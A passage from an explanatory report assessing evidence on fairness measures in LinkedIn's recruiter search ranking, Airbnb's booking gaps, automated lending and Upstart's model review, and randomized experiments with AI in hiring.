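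*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes the three-week test, in which a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters got the new ranking and the rest got the old one. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. A search fails this measure if a gender falls short of its expected share at any point in the list, so the old rankings were less lopsided than the 33% suggests. Within the first 100 results, the worse-represented gender had on average about 77% of its expected share under the old ranking and 99% under the new one.

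The number of messages recruiters sent and the number of positive replies they received each changed by no more than 1%. LinkedIn took this as evidence that the correction didn't harm its customers, and gave the new ranking to all recruiters worldwide.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, even though LinkedIn ran the test itself. But the published results don't divide the messages by gender or count hires, so the totals would look the same if recruiters had skipped the women the software moved up and written to the same men as before. LinkedIn had the records to check whether this happened. The method also treats everyone who matches a search as qualified, so it can't detect an unnecessary requirement, which was also the problem in the earlier licence example.

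### Airbnb's booking gap

On Airbnb, discrimination comes mostly from hosts. Before 2020, an outside experiment found that guests with distinctively Black names were about 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names (recounted by Michigan Public, 2022). In 2020, Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse, which measures how often US guests get the bookings they request, grouped by the race others would perceive them to be.

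| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black guests who got their booking | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| White guests who got their booking | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Black failure rate ÷ white failure rate | 1.46 | 1.37 |

The first three rows come from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), which emphasises that the gap nearly halved. The last row follows from the same figures but shows a smaller improvement. Black guests were 46% more likely than white guests to have a booking fail, and that fell to 37%. The gap narrowed mostly because bookings failed less often for everyone. That still helped Black guests, whose failure rate fell from 8.6% to 5.2%.

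The 2021 gap was much smaller than the 16% in the outside experiment, partly because the two measured different things. Airbnb counts all bookings, and most go through Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without asking the host.

Airbnb has published a separate effect for only one of its changes. In 2018, it stopped showing hosts a guest's photo before they accepted the booking, though they could still see the guest's first name. This narrowed the gap between Black and white guests by less than half a percentage point, or about a fifth, and made no significant difference for other groups.

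Airbnb attributes the later improvement partly to two changes, neither of which adjusts anything by race. The first was wider access to Instant Book, which lets guests book without the host's approval. Hosts can limit the feature to guests with good reviews, and Black and Latino guests used it less, largely because many had no review history, The Spokesman-Review reported. In November 2022 Airbnb loosened the conditions, removing a neutral-looking rule that shut out newcomers, and estimated that at least 5 million more people would qualify. The second change made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer of them unanswered.

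Airbnb hasn't said how much each change contributed, and comparing two years can't separate the effects of those changes from shifts in travel, prices or the mix of guests. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. Airbnb's two updates give different 2021 rates for Latino guests, 94.4% and 93.4%, without explaining the difference.

Oregon offered a better test. Under a 2019 legal settlement, Airbnb agreed to hide the first names of guests from that state, and hosts there began to see only initials in early 2022. The company committed to this for at least two years, Skift (2022) reported. Because the change affected guests from one state, Airbnb could have compared their bookings with those of guests from elsewhere, before and after. It said it would "take any learnings from this process" to guide later work, according to InsideHook, but that statement did not commit it to publishing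 them. Neither its 2022 summary nor its 2024 update gives a result. A published result would be useful to other companies too, since hiding names is one of the cheapest measures available.

### Automation in lending

Emergency loans made during the COVID-19 pandemic provide the clearest evidence that automation can narrow a racial gap. The US government's Paycheck Protection Program offered small businesses government-guaranteed loans through private lenders, who had no reason to worry about default but could still choose whom to serve. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found that online lenders with automated processing made more than half of the loans to Black-owned businesses, though they made less than a fifth of all loans. The difference was larger in places with more racial hostility.

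Because Black owners might simply have preferred online lenders, the researchers looked at traditional banks that automated their processing while the programme was running. These banks then lent more to Black-owned businesses. Part of the reason was cost, since automation makes small loans worthwhile and lets a bank serve customers far from its branches. The rest seems to come from removing the loan officer's discretion.

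In ordinary lending, software has to estimate risk and set a price, and the results are mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared US mortgages for which the lender carried no credit risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than equally risky white borrowers. For mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at others. For mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, it was smaller at online lenders in some years. Even without a loan officer's prejudice, software can still set higher rates for people who are less likely to shop around.

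A more accurate model may not help either. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) simulated a switch from older statistical methods to machine learning in US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. So the result from the pandemic loans supports automating the processing of applications, but is weak evidence for a new way of scoring them.

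### Upstart's search for a fairer model

Banks use Upstart's model to make personal loans through its US platform. According to company figures published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2019, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose for every racial group tested, but such increases can occur without narrowing the gaps between groups.

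After a consumer group criticised Upstart's use of education data, the company agreed in 2020 to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The firm also searched for alternatives with a smaller disparity, using methods like those described earlier.

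The search found candidates, but the two sides couldn't agree on whether Upstart should adopt one. They disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must be willing to give up and how to tell a real loss of accuracy from statistical noise. The last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), recorded an impasse.

In this unusually open review, the monitor could test Upstart's model directly, while Guidehouse saw only totals from Meta. But the monitor couldn't make Upstart change anything, whereas Guidehouse was checking targets that a court could enforce. The monitor's reports show that a fairer model was possible on past data. Upstart didn't adopt the proposed alternative, so the reports can't show how borrowers would have fared under it.

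### Experiments with AI in hiring

Several recent experiments randomly assigned real job applicants to an AI system or to people. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci ran two in the technology sector. In the first, they told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a person would. Women are usually less likely than men to finish such an application, but the gap was smaller when applicants expected AI. A follow-up survey suggests that women expected a human assessor to be biased.

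In the second experiment, people with experience in the field assessed the applicants. They scored women lower than men when they worked alone, but the difference disappeared when they could see the AI's scores. The result depends on the tool, since people in the hiring experiment described earlier copied a biased assistant. Avery and colleagues calculated that their tool would have left fewer women among the top applicants than human assessment did only if it had been heavily biased against women.

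In the largest experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel tracked applicants from the interview into employment. They worked with a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

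Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Since the last two increases were almost the same, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay 30 days as the others, and the gain came from hiring more of them. About half as many applicants reported gender discrimination. That is encouraging, but it measures how applicants felt about the interview and doesn't show whether the company hired men and women more equally. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

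*Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested a structured AI interview as a replacement for ordinary résumé screening. About 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job went through one or the other. Those who got through then had the same final interview with a person who didn't know which route they had taken. About 53% of the AI group passed this interview, compared with 29% of the résumé group. The AI route also selected people with less experience and fewer advanced qualifications, so it may help applicants whose ability doesn't show on a résumé.

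All three studies compared AI with people reading or interviewing in the usual way. The AI asked everyone similar questions, was available at any hour, and may also have been less prejudiced. None of the studies compared a corrected model with an uncorrected one, so the gains come from automation and more consistent interviews and don't show that debiasing works. The pymetrics records can't show this either, because they include no uncorrected models.

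An employer could separate the effects of automation and correction by randomly assigning applicants to human screening, an uncorrected model, or the same model with a correction. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of automation, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the correction. LinkedIn has already run an experiment comparing the last two, and would only need to add data on who was hired.
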